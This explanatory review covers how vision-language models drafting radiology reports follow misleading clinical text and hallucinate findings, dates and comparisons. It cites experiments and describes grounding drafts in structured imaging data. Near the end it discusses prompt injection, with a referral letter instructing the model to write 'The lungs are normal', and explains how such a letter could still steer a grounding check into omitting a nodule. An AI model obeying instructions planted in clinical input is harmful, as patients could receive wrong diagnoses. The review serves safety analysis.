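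A simpler way to find out which source a model relies on is to pair one patient's image with another patient's text. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* with six open models, which classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal and eye scans as healthy or showing glaucoma. The swapped text always came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. For two of the models, the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 60% of all chest X-ray cases. Swapping the images had little effect. The text swap also made the models' probabilities for their answers less reliable, and the models tended to assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

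*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers used 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half with exactly one of five conditions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct with matching text and image | Agreed with the image after a text swap | Agreed with the text after an image swap | Correct from text only | Correct from image only |
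|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

When text and image conflicted, all four models nearly always followed the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no more resistant to it than the two open models, even though they were the only two that could extract any information from the image alone. Adding the image to the text did not improve their accuracy.

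The paper also reports the share of correct answers that became wrong, but those figures don't match its own formula, so the accuracy figures are safer to use. For example, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, which means at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong, but the paper reports 62%.

A bigger difficulty is that the text for the chest X-rays in the 2025 experiment was the radiology report, and the 2026 paper describes its text as clinical history in some places and as the report on the image in others. If a model receives a radiologist's report and an X-ray that it can barely read, relying on the report is sensible. These experiments show that the models would not notice if the hospital attached the wrong patient's report. They are weaker evidence about how models respond to an ordinary indication, which rarely contains the answer. Consistent with this, misleading indications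 had a smaller effect in MC-CXR.

### Irrelevant reports

Restrepo and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when the right text appears among material that should not matter. They had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each patient, covering a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. The earlier reports were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal.

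With all five reports added, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66%, and MedGemma 1.5, which its developers adapted to medicine, fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-5 lost only two points and Gemini 3 Pro only one, but both had done very badly when the text about the current examination was false. A model's ability to disregard an old knee X-ray is therefore weak evidence that it will reject a false statement about the lungs.

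This is the most encouraging result for hospitals that want to attach a patient's earlier reports, but it has limits. The reports were synthetic and few, while a real record can hold dozens. One of the five was a report of an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. That report is relevant, and the study does not show its effect separately.

### Confident wording

The way a referrer phrases a claim may affect how much weight the model gives it. The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a study in which Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested ten models on 400 radiology exam questions, half of them with images. The team asked each four-option question once in neutral form and three more times with a misleading addition.

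| Addition to the question | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

On image questions, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so the additions must have drawn the models towards particular wrong answers. Dietrich suggests that training rewards models for going along with confident phrasing. The additions may have done more harm on image questions because text overrides the information in the image. Models may also be easier to mislead when they are uncertain, since they were already much less accurate on these questions without the additions.

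The prominent but misleading fact most resembles the false history in the clinic's letter. It lowered the models' scores by only about four points on text questions but by nearly 40 on image questions. Exam questions differ greatly from referrals, though, and the additions were part of the question itself. A letter that calls a nodule "definitely growing" might have more effect than one that calls it "possibly larger", but none of these studies compared two such letters.

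### Telling the model that the history may be wrong

An operator could try warning the model. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with GPT-5.5, using the 73 X-rays it had read correctly without context. They compared their usual instructions with two alternatives, one that named the current image as the main evidence and another that told the model to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it.

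In the pilot, telling the model that the image was the main evidence made no clear difference. With the warning about disagreement, the switch-to-wrong rate fell from 54.8% to 37.0% for misleading earlier reports and from 76.7% to 41.1% for misleading preliminary notes. In the 2026 study, Restrepo and colleagues told their models to put the image first, which also had no meaningful effect. The warning may have worked better because it told the model what to do in a conflict, but one pilot with one model can't establish that.

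Dietrich and colleagues tried two other warnings. Asking the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering raised accuracy on image questions by 15.8 points. Showing it an example of a biased question that had led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.9 points. Neither brought accuracy back to its level on the neutral questions.

Lee and colleagues did not repeat the pilot's tests with reliable context, so the warning may have made GPT-5.5 less likely to use clinical history in general. A model that ignores every referral letter will not repeat false history, but it will also miss useful information in accurate letters.

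### From single answers to whole reports

Choosing a letter from a list is a much narrower task than writing a report. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured what a model does with misleading text when it drafts freely. They asked LLaVA 1.5 to report 100 chest X-rays under three conditions: from the image alone, with three reports from other patients whose X-rays looked similar, and with three reports chosen to conflict with the image. The similar reports were not meant as false history, since hospitals might add them on purpose as examples for the model to learn from, but the effect is the same as if someone had filed another patient's report in the record.

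With the similar reports, 76% of the drafts contained a finding that appeared in those reports but not in the radiologist's report on the X-ray, compared with 98% with the conflicting reports. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because three reports mention many findings. The team estimated the chance level at 18% by comparing the reports with drafts made from the image alone.

The model also copied whole phrases. When the model was given the similar reports, 95% of its drafts contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in another patient's report but not in the correct one. None of the drafts made from the image alone did. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent", which describes another woman's surgical history.

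Idoko and colleagues call such findings hallucinations because the X-ray does not support them, but text in the input did, so they fit the definition of misleading context. The similar reports also improved the match between the drafts' findings and the radiologist's, raising a combined score from 0.20 to 0.40. The score fell to 0.04 with the conflicting reports.

LLaVA 1.5 is an old general-purpose model that missed most of the abnormalities in every condition, and a purpose-built drafting system would presumably copy less false text. The experiment still covers part of what the multiple-choice tests left out, because it shows that a model can carry false text into a report when it writes freely.

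### When a model wrote the referral

Referring doctors use language models too, so the clinic's letter may be partly machine-written. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) studied how models handle model-written text. One model added text to the records of 300 hospital admissions. Up to seven models, depending on the test, then wrote the summary of the hospital stay that goes into a discharge letter. One of the seven was the model that had added the text. No images were involved, so the task is closest to summarising a patient's history before a scan.

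In the first experiment, the added text summarized notes already in the record and was meant to be accurate but redundant. Hospital summaries generated from these records were slightly worse than those generated from records padded with the same amount of copied human text. When the additions made up a quarter of the record, word overlap with the clinician's own summary fell by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the reading model. For the main model, this drop was about half the ordinary variation between two runs on the same record.

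When a model rephrased the copied human notes without changing their content, overlap changed by less than 0.1 points, so the loss seems to have come from the content of the generated summaries rather than their wording. The hospital summaries became longer and included more claims that the clinician had left out, but the share of claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed. The model that read its own notes did no better or worse than the others.

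The second experiment is more relevant to referrals. Liu and colleagues used a model to insert a diagnosis that was not in the record, worded as a possibility. The main model summarizing the records repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it does not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five other models repeated the inserted diagnosis in about 3% to 31% of cases, and the one that repeated it most often was also rated the most accurate on the original records.

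The models turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases. Overall quality scores were practically the same with and without the insertions, so a hospital that tracks only an average quality score would miss this kind of error.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that only 14 of the inserted diagnoses were unsupported, while most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These are small numbers from one reviewer, in records that predate language models. The models had arguably done what they were asked, because the record did list the diagnosis as possible. If software at the clinic adds "growth not excluded" to a letter, a faithful summary will include the phrase, and it will look like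 a doctor's concern to the radiology department.

### Radiologists are swayed by history too

Clinical history can mislead radiologists as well as language models. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a CT request that mentions probable Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, which may lead the radiologist to attribute a bowel mass to Crohn's and discount cancer. *Interpreting mammograms* (University of Washington, 1996) describes an experiment in which deliberately false histories led an average of four out of ten radiologists to change an earlier diagnosis. Only one in ten changed a recommendation about biopsy.

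The radiologists' rate of four in ten isn't directly comparable to the 45.6% of right answers that changed with misleading indications in MC-CXR, though the two are close. The radiologists saw five false histories each and could change their minds in either direction, while the MC-CXR figure includes only changes from right to wrong. Settling whether models are worse would require giving radiologists and models the same images with the same false histories, which none of the studies above did.

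A stronger version of the objection is that following the text is often correct. History generally makes human readers more accurate, and a weak reader of images has even more reason to rely on it. In MC-CXR, GPT-5.5 was right in 30.4% of cases from the X-ray alone, 41.2% with a reliable earlier report and 15.4% with a misleading one. If *p* is the share of earlier reports that are reliable, its accuracy with reports is 41.2*p* + 15.4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 30.4 when *p* is above about 0.58. By this rough calculation, earlier reports would help GPT-5.5 unless more than about four in ten were misleading. Indications could be misleading far more often and still help, because a misleading one lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

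There is a good argument for giving the model the clinical history, but it doesn't justify letting the history decide what the draft says about the images. The radiologist already has the referral letter and wants to know what the scan shows. If the model writes "growing nodule, left upper lobe" because that phrase is in the letter, the radiologist seems to have two sources that agree, when there is only one. Such drafts could be right most of the time and still be useless for checking the referral.

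Radiologists also have protections that the models in these experiments lacked, because they can call the clinic and choose the order in which they look at things. *Let us talk about mistakes* advises them to make their own interpretation before reading an earlier report, and the University of Washington researchers recommended interpreting mammograms before reading the medical history. A model that receives the image and letter together doesn't interpret the image first unless the operator arranges it, for example by having the model draft from the image before it gets the text.

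### Proper use of the history

History should guide where the model looks and how it interprets what is there. It should not replace what the image shows.

For the chest CT, the letter should therefore make the model examine the left upper lobe closely. The draft should then report no nodule in that lobe and an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, and point out that this differs from the letter. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* similarly suggests that radiologists could note in the report any conflict with earlier imaging. The draft should describe a nodule as "growing" only if the model has an earlier scan or measurement to compare. Otherwise it can attribute the claim of growth to the letter and state that no earlier scan was available.

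Clinical history can properly change how an image is interpreted, because an image often fits several diagnoses. A patchy shadow in the lung may be an infection in a patient with fever, but scarring in a patient who has had radiotherapy. The description in the findings should be the same for both patients, but the impression can differ.

Findings should sometimes change with the clinical history, because it can help readers notice what is in the image. In one study cited in *Diagnostic Limitations, Patient Characteristics, and Confounding Factors Impacting Neurotologic Lesion Imaging*, readers detected 52% of strokes on CT when they knew that a stroke was suspected and 38% when they did not. But the history can also lead readers to report things that are not in the image. *Reporting instructions significantly impact false positive rates when reading chest radiographs* found that radiologists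 who were told to look for nodules reported more false ones but not significantly more real ones.

A hospital can run the same images with two different histories to see whether the draft changes, but it needs an independent reading of the images to tell whether the change is an error. MC-CXR has such a reading, but some of its cases may still be debatable. Its possible answers include both "lung opacity", which is a description, and "pneumonia", a diagnosis doctors often make when a patient with an opacity also has a history of fever and cough. If the correct answer was "lung opacity" and a rewritten indication suggested pneumonia, a model that chose "pneumonia" would count as misled, although a radiologist given the same indication might well have written the same thing.

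## Statements that no source supports

Cleaning the referral text would not stop a model from inventing a date for the earlier scan, such as 12 March, because this error arises when the clinic's letter leaves out the date.

### What counts as a hallucination

A statement in a draft is a hallucination only if no part of the model's input (images, referral text, earlier reports or recorded measurements) supports it. A statement that even one source supports is not a hallucination, even if that source is wrong.

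A draft can depart from its sources in several ways, and not all of them are hallucinations.

| Departure | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The letter gives 12 mm and the hospital's records 8 mm, but the draft says 18 mm | Yes, no source gives 18 mm |
| Addition | The draft dates the earlier scan | Yes |
| Omission | The draft leaves out the nodule | No, it states nothing unsupported |
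| More certainty or severity | The radiologist dictates "possible scarring" and the draft says "scarring" | Yes, the source supports only the possibility |
| Less certainty or severity | The radiologist dictates "marked emphysema" and the draft says "emphysema" | No, the draft omits the severity |

A small change in wording can change the type of error. If the images show a nodule, a draft that doesn't mention it omits a finding, but a draft that says "no nodules" contradicts the images.

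These categories describe whether a draft is faithful, not whether it is true, so a reviewer can apply them using only the model's input.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) uses nearly the same definition for computer-generated text in general. Work on medical imaging often uses a different one. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines hallucination as output that is clinically coherent but factually incorrect, and counts omissions as well. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* also counts omissions. Under the factual definition, repeating the letter's "growing" is a hallucination, but guessing the right date is not.

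The definition is harder to apply to images, because readers can disagree about what an image supports. If a model reports fluid around a normal lung, the statement has no support and is a hallucination under the definition used here, but radiologists would call the same mistake by a colleague a misreading. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a hallucination only if nobody could derive it from the single X-ray the model received, as when a report refers to a side view or the patient's history. They score false findings separately, as detection errors.

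### Four hard cases

Suppose the model writes that an earlier scan took place on 12 March, and the hospital's archive confirms the date. The date is still a hallucination because the model had no source for it. A test that gave credit for lucky guesses would make the system look more reliable than it is.

"The bones are normal" is a standard phrase in radiology reports. If a model drafts from images and the bones look normal, the images support the phrase, even if the model wrote it only because it is common. If the model condenses dictated findings that don't mention the bones, no source supports the phrase. Comparing a draft with its sources cannot show whether the model wrote a phrase that fits the patient only because it is common. To find out, a tester has to change the image and see whether the phrase stays.

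A draft may advise another CT in 12 months because guidelines on lung nodules often recommend repeat scans. Unless the operator has put the guideline in the input, this recommendation has no source and counts as a hallucination, even though radiologists rely on the same general knowledge. The right interval depends on the nodule's size and history. If the referral letter misstates these, a model that relies on it would apply the guideline to a growing 12 mm nodule.

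**A model may compare the new scan with an earlier one it never received.** In the example, "Unchanged since the previous examination" happens to be true of the patient, but it is still a hallucination if the input held only the new scan and the letter. It would be faithful if the input also held the hospital's earlier report, so a reviewer has to know exactly what the model received.

### Learning the usual wording

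One cause of hallucination is that models learn how reports usually read. During training, a drafting model predicts radiologists' reports one token at a time, and software measures how badly it does. The formula, as *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* gives it, is

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍₁₎ … *y*₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Here *x* is the input, *T* is the number of tokens in the radiologist's report, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which falls whenever the model gives the radiologist's next token a higher probability, whether that increase comes from using the image or from learned patterns in reports.

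A model can often write normal findings from its familiarity with typical reports, without relying on the image. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) argues that training on sentences about normal anatomy mostly reinforces the model's language habits, whereas it can learn to predict abnormalities only by using the image. When the researchers trained the model on abnormal findings alone, its F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed findings, rose from 0.304 to 0.427. Some of the gain may have come from the task being easier, because the model no longer had to write full reports.

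In extreme cases, a model writes the same report for many different scans. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) compared drafts for 1,564 CT scans. CT-CHAT, one of the models tested, gave an identical normal report for 452 of them (28.9%), whatever the scan showed. The most common radiologist-written report appeared 13 times (0.8%).

Replacing the image tests more directly whether a model uses it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions and replaced X-rays with others for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap had made them wrong, and another answered yes whatever the image showed. A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, better than two systems that also had the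 images. A model that can answer questions without the image can presumably also write a sentence reporting a normal finding without it, although drafting a report is a different task.

### Comparisons learned from incomplete records

Models invent comparisons with earlier scans because training collections often pair a report with the current image only. Radiologists routinely compare a scan with earlier ones, so the model learns to predict phrases such as "unchanged" or "new since the prior exam" from an input that doesn't contain the earlier scan.

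Suppose a share *q* of the training reports for similar images contain a comparison, and nothing in the input indicates which ones. If the model gives a comparison the probability *p*, its average loss on that choice is

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If 40% of the reports contain a comparison, a well-trained model gives one a probability of 40%. When software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, about 40% of the drafts will contain a comparison, including drafts for patients who have never had a scan before.

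*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) identified hallucinated references to earlier studies in several early systems. The best evidence that training data causes them comes from *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), in which 43.0% of generated reports referred to earlier studies that the model had not received. Removing sentences with such references from the training reports and retraining the model cut these hallucinations by 99.8%, but also lowered a measure of clinical accuracy by 4.0%.

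Another remedy is to put the missing information into the training input. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* compares two versions of MedGemma-4B, one trained on the current image alone and the other also given the indication, technique and earlier studies where available. It tests both without any of this added context, so any comparison with an earlier study has to be invented. The image-only version invented comparisons in 22.9% of findings sections and 43.8% of impressions. The other version had training examples from which to learn that comparisons go with earlier studies, but it still invented them in 10.7% of findings sections and 25.8% of impressions.

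These counts come from software that searches for words such as "stable", "recent" and "increased", some of which can also describe a single image. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) checked a similar word search against radiologists on 165 drafts. The software found an average of 0.76 references to prior exams per draft and the radiologists found 0.63, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than those above.

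### Filling a gap

A model can make up a missing fact even when it has learned the right pattern. Once the draft contains "compared with CT of", a date is by far the most likely continuation, because real reports have one there. The model has to pick a next token even if no particular date is very probable.

Developers could train a model to write "date not available" instead of inventing a date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training and testing encourage guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. The paper discusses language models in general, but scoring a draft by its overlap with the radiologist's report has much the same effect, because a plausible date overlaps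 more than a blank does.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested what models do when a question outside radiology lacks a fact needed to answer it. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but in 471 cases they attempted an answer, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. In 27 of the 471 cases (5.7%), the models stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first. Wrong answers contained cautious wording about as often when a fact was missing (27.3%) as when the question was complete (22.3%). If drafting models behave similarly, a radiologist can't rely on cautious wording to tell which details the model guessed.

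### Patient summaries of altered reports

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, a large study from Stanford University, measured how well models preserve the wording of a report. The team collected impressions from 13,801 CT and MRI reports and built a dictionary of 247 terms, each with substitutes that would change a report's meaning, such as "severe" for "mild". A radiologist validated the dictionary. Software altered the impressions by swapping up to 1, 4 or 16 terms, or removing one or more points.

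The models summarised only 300 of these reports, in plain language for patients. Six models, two sets of instructions and five levels of alteration produced 18,000 evaluation pairs (300 × 6 × 2 × 5), each with one summary of the original impression and one of the altered version. GPT-5 judged the summary of the altered version and counted any new finding, description or recommendation as a hallucination. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one hallucination after terms were swapped.

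| Model | Detailed instructions | One-sentence instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.2% | 61.1% |

The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked between MedGemma and Llama 3.1. Rates were lower when the team removed points instead of swapping terms, at 14.0% and 18.2% for GPT-5-mini and between 23.3% and 27.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MedGemma.

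None of these figures is a rate for ordinary reports, because the judge scored only summaries of altered ones. Some swaps produced impressions that a radiologist would be unlikely to write, and hallucinations became more common with more swaps. The removal figures may be closer to normal use, since the remaining text was usually intact.

The team also measured how often a changed term failed to show up in the summary.

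| Kind of term changed | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Severity and other descriptors | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

In one example, the altered impression described "marked" enlargement of lymph nodes near the right lung, but the summary omitted "marked" and said only that they were enlarged. Of the words the team singled out, the models missed "suspicious" most often, each more than half the time. Some of the misses may be errors by the judge, GPT-5, because a change counted as missed whenever GPT-5 left it off its list of differences.

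To find out what kinds of hallucination occurred, two radiology residents read 105 summaries by GPT-5-mini. At least two of the three assessors (the residents and GPT-5) found hallucinations in 66 of them. The team sorted the 100 hallucinations in those summaries by type:

- follow-up recommendations: 45
- added reasoning: 15
- added expressions of confidence: 12
- added details: 11
- invented descriptors: 9
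- invented locations: 6
- invented diseases: 2

The residents found hallucinations in 66 of 105 summaries (63%), about twice the share that GPT-5, the automated judge, flagged for the same model and instruction. The residents evidently counted more additions as hallucinations than GPT-5 did. They also disagreed with each other more about hallucinations than about anything else they rated.

The detailed instructions told the models to explain what the findings meant for the patient, which encouraged reasoning and advice that the impression doesn't contain. A system that drafts reports would probably add less of both, because it isn't writing for patients. The missed terms are more relevant to drafting, because a model that writes an impression from dictated findings also has to condense text without losing the side, the severity or the degree of doubt.

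### Questions about chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models that work from images. They gave each model 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients and asked three questions about each X-ray, for a total of 15,408 evaluations. One question asked for a description of all findings, one asked whether a particular finding was present, and one asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). Software compared the answers with 12 kinds of abnormality extracted from the radiologists' reports.

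| Model | Describe the findings | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

These are rates of answers with at least one error. They overstate hallucination as defined here because Wang and Li include omissions. Of the 44,888 individual errors they counted, 50.3% were invented findings and 30.2% were omissions. The rest included wrong locations and faulty reasoning.

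The results for normal X-rays are easier to interpret because these images contain no abnormality for the model to omit from the software's list. Across the three questions, GPT-5.1 reported a false finding in 54.0% of its answers about normal X-rays, Gemini 3 Flash in 89.1% and Qwen2-VL in 43.4%. BiomedCLIP did so in 7.6%, but it matches images to a fixed list of findings and doesn't write text.

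Even these rates include responses to the request for a differential diagnosis, which has no good answer when the X-ray is normal. A keyword search could easily count pneumonia as a false finding when the model only listed it as a possibility. The request to describe the findings is the closest of the three to drafting a report.

The low rates for yes-or-no questions are misleading in a different way. The correct answer was yes in 79% of cases, so a model that always said yes would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had error rates of almost exactly 21%, and Wang and Li found that both usually answered yes. When the results were adjusted for this imbalance, LLaVA-NeXT did no better than chance, while GPT-5.1, which had a higher error rate, was right 74.2% of the time.

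The errors fit the idea that models reproduce the usual wording of reports. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity and fluid around the lung. They tended to miss rarer ones, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of collapsed lungs. Prompting the models for confidence scores did little to identify errors. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence score of 100% for 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error.

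Wang and Li also tried combining the models, so that a finding counted only if enough of them reported it.

| Rule for accepting a finding | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two models | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three models | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four models | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by how well each model judges its own confidence | 9.9% | 35.8% |
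| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The paper reports that the last rule reduces invented findings by 84.8%. But the baseline for that figure accepts any finding that at least one of the six models reports, which is a lower standard than using a single model. The last rule also misses more than half of the real findings. In a drafting system, it would replace invented findings, which a radiologist can see and delete, with omissions, which nothing in the draft would prompt the radiologist to correct.

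### Rates in drafted impressions and reports

*Large language models in radiology reporting* (Artsi, Klang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies published up to July 2025. All the models tested hallucinated, both those that turn written findings into impressions (11 studies) and those that draft full reports from images (4 studies).

Lim and colleagues provide the clearest count for full reports. They had five models draft reports from the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul, without clinical information or earlier images. Three chest radiologists rated these drafts and the original reports without knowing who or what had written them. In the table, "serious disagreement" means the rater thought the report contained an unacceptable, clinically significant error.

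| Source of the report | Ratings that found a hallucination | Ratings of serious disagreement | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 5 |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 275 |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 32 |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 46 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 19 |

In this test, reports could be wrong even when the hallucination rate was low. The radiologists almost never referred to anything outside the image, but in 13.9% of the ratings of their reports, the rater found a serious error. MAIRA-2 had the highest hallucination rate, possibly because its developers built it to use clinical context that it did not receive here.

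AIRead's result is impressive but needs independent confirmation, because two of the five authors are affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes it. The radiologists may also have done worse than usual, because a doctors' strike added to their workload during part of the study. Korean X-ray reports are very short, and the team excluded patients whose original reports compared the X-ray with an earlier one, so the results may differ where longer reports and comparisons are normal.

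*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, a recent study, had ten clinicians rate the quality of impressions for 200 CT scans of cancer patients but didn't count hallucinations. On a three-point scale for correctness, independent radiologists gave an average of 2.80 to the original impressions, 2.85 to those from a model adapted to the hospital's reports and 2.88 to those from a general-purpose model. Several authors work for Rad AI, which sells impression-drafting software. The independent radiologists' agreement on correctness was barely better than chance, so these averages can't rule out an occasional invented detail.

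The closest available count comes from a narrower task, summarising reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in four models. Of the hallucinations, 44.7% concerned the side of the affected vessel and 30.7% concerned the name of the reopened vessel. These errors would be serious in an impression, and a reader could not detect them from the wording alone.

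### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates of unsupported statements range from about 1% to nearly 100%, and much of the variation comes from differences in the task. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a model moved the text of existing reports into templates. The information was already in words, so there was little need to add any. Radiology residents found unsupported content in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. Among the 50 reports of each type that matched their originals least well, missing text was the main error in more than 60%, while hallucination was the main error in only one X-ray report and three CT reports.

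*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested how general-purpose chatbots interpret X-rays, CT and MRI images. The chatbots invented findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments. Adding clinical information lowered the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%, which is consistent with models filling gaps with guesses. The drop doesn't show that the models read the images better, because a model can also infer a correct finding from the history.

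A system's hallucination rate also depends on whether researchers count statements or reports and, if they count reports, on how long the reports are. Suppose 2% of a system's statements are unsupported and the errors are independent. A report with *n* statements then contains at least one unsupported statement with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five statements and 33% for 20.

Wang and Li's data fit this calculation. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without errors averaged 402. Wang and Li suggest flagging long answers for review. But length is a poor guide to errors when comparing different systems. MedGemma wrote by far the longest reports in the Seoul study and had fewer hallucinations than the other three open models.

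Hallucination rates also depend on who or what does the counting and on the reference used. Word searches overcounted invented comparisons, and GPT-5 seems to have found fewer hallucinations in patient summaries than the residents did. Wang and Li compared answers with the radiologist's report, so a real abnormality that the radiologist left out would count as the model's invention. Lim and colleagues asked what the image could support in principle, so their count excludes most false findings.

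None of these studies checked every statement in a draft against the images, the referral text and the earlier reports together, as the definition of hallucination used here requires. A hospital therefore can't use the published figures to estimate the hallucination rate of its own drafting system, even if it uses one of the models tested.

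## Grounding the draft in structured imaging data

A hospital can try to prevent all three failures in the chest CT by letting the model state findings only from data the hospital has recorded itself. This is a form of grounding, which requires each statement in a draft to be based on an identified source. Here, the sources are recorded fields, such as the nodule's lobe and size, rather than sentences in a letter.

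### What structured imaging data contains

Structured imaging data consists of findings, measurements and study details that software stores in defined fields, each with its own permitted values. A radiologist might dictate "stable 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe". In structured form, the same information takes up several fields:

- the finding, as a code from a shared vocabulary (nodule)
- a measurement with its unit (8 mm)
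- the location and laterality (upper lobe, right)
- the date of the study
- a link to the earlier study used for comparison

Software can compare structured fields exactly. It can subtract one diameter from another or detect that "left" and "right" differ, which is much harder to do reliably when the values are written in sentences.

Several standards define these fields. DICOM Structured Reporting, part of the same standard as the image files, stores results as a tree of items with coded names. An item for a nodule's diameter might contain the number 8, the unit millimetres and a reference to the image on which it was measured. RadElement is a public collection of common data elements, which are standard questions with permitted answers. The Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology maintain it. Its element for the composition of a lung nodule offers answers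 such as solid, part-solid and ground-glass. FHIR, a newer standard from the organisation behind the HL7 message format, divides the health record into units called resources. Its resource for an imaging study has a "started" field, which gives the date and time the study began. A drafting system that reads this field doesn't have to guess the date of an earlier scan.

DICOM Structured Reporting and FHIR both allow free text, so data in these formats is not necessarily coded. Many hospitals also have little structured data. Most radiology reports are still narratives, according to *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, which attributes this to longer reporting times, disagreement about templates and disruption to dictation. Imaging requests are becoming structured faster in some places. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a project covering 266,029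 outpatient imaging orders in which AI-assisted analysis raised the share of structured orders from 34.6% to 67.3%.

### The argument for grounding

The argument has three premises:

- The draft may state a finding only if a recorded field contains it.
- Referral text cannot write to those fields.
- Software checks every sentence of the draft against the fields.

It concludes that referral text cannot change the findings stated in the draft.

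This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the model to resist prompt injection. If the model followed the instruction in the clinic's letter and wrote "The lungs are normal", the check would reject the sentence because no field in the imaging data supports it.

But the conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. They restrict what the draft may include, but they don't require it to include anything. If the hospital has recorded *n* findings, 2ⁿ selections of them would pass the check, including an empty one. With five findings, 16 of the 32 selections leave out the nodule. A letter in the model's input could lead it to choose one of those 16, and every sentence in the draft would still be correct.

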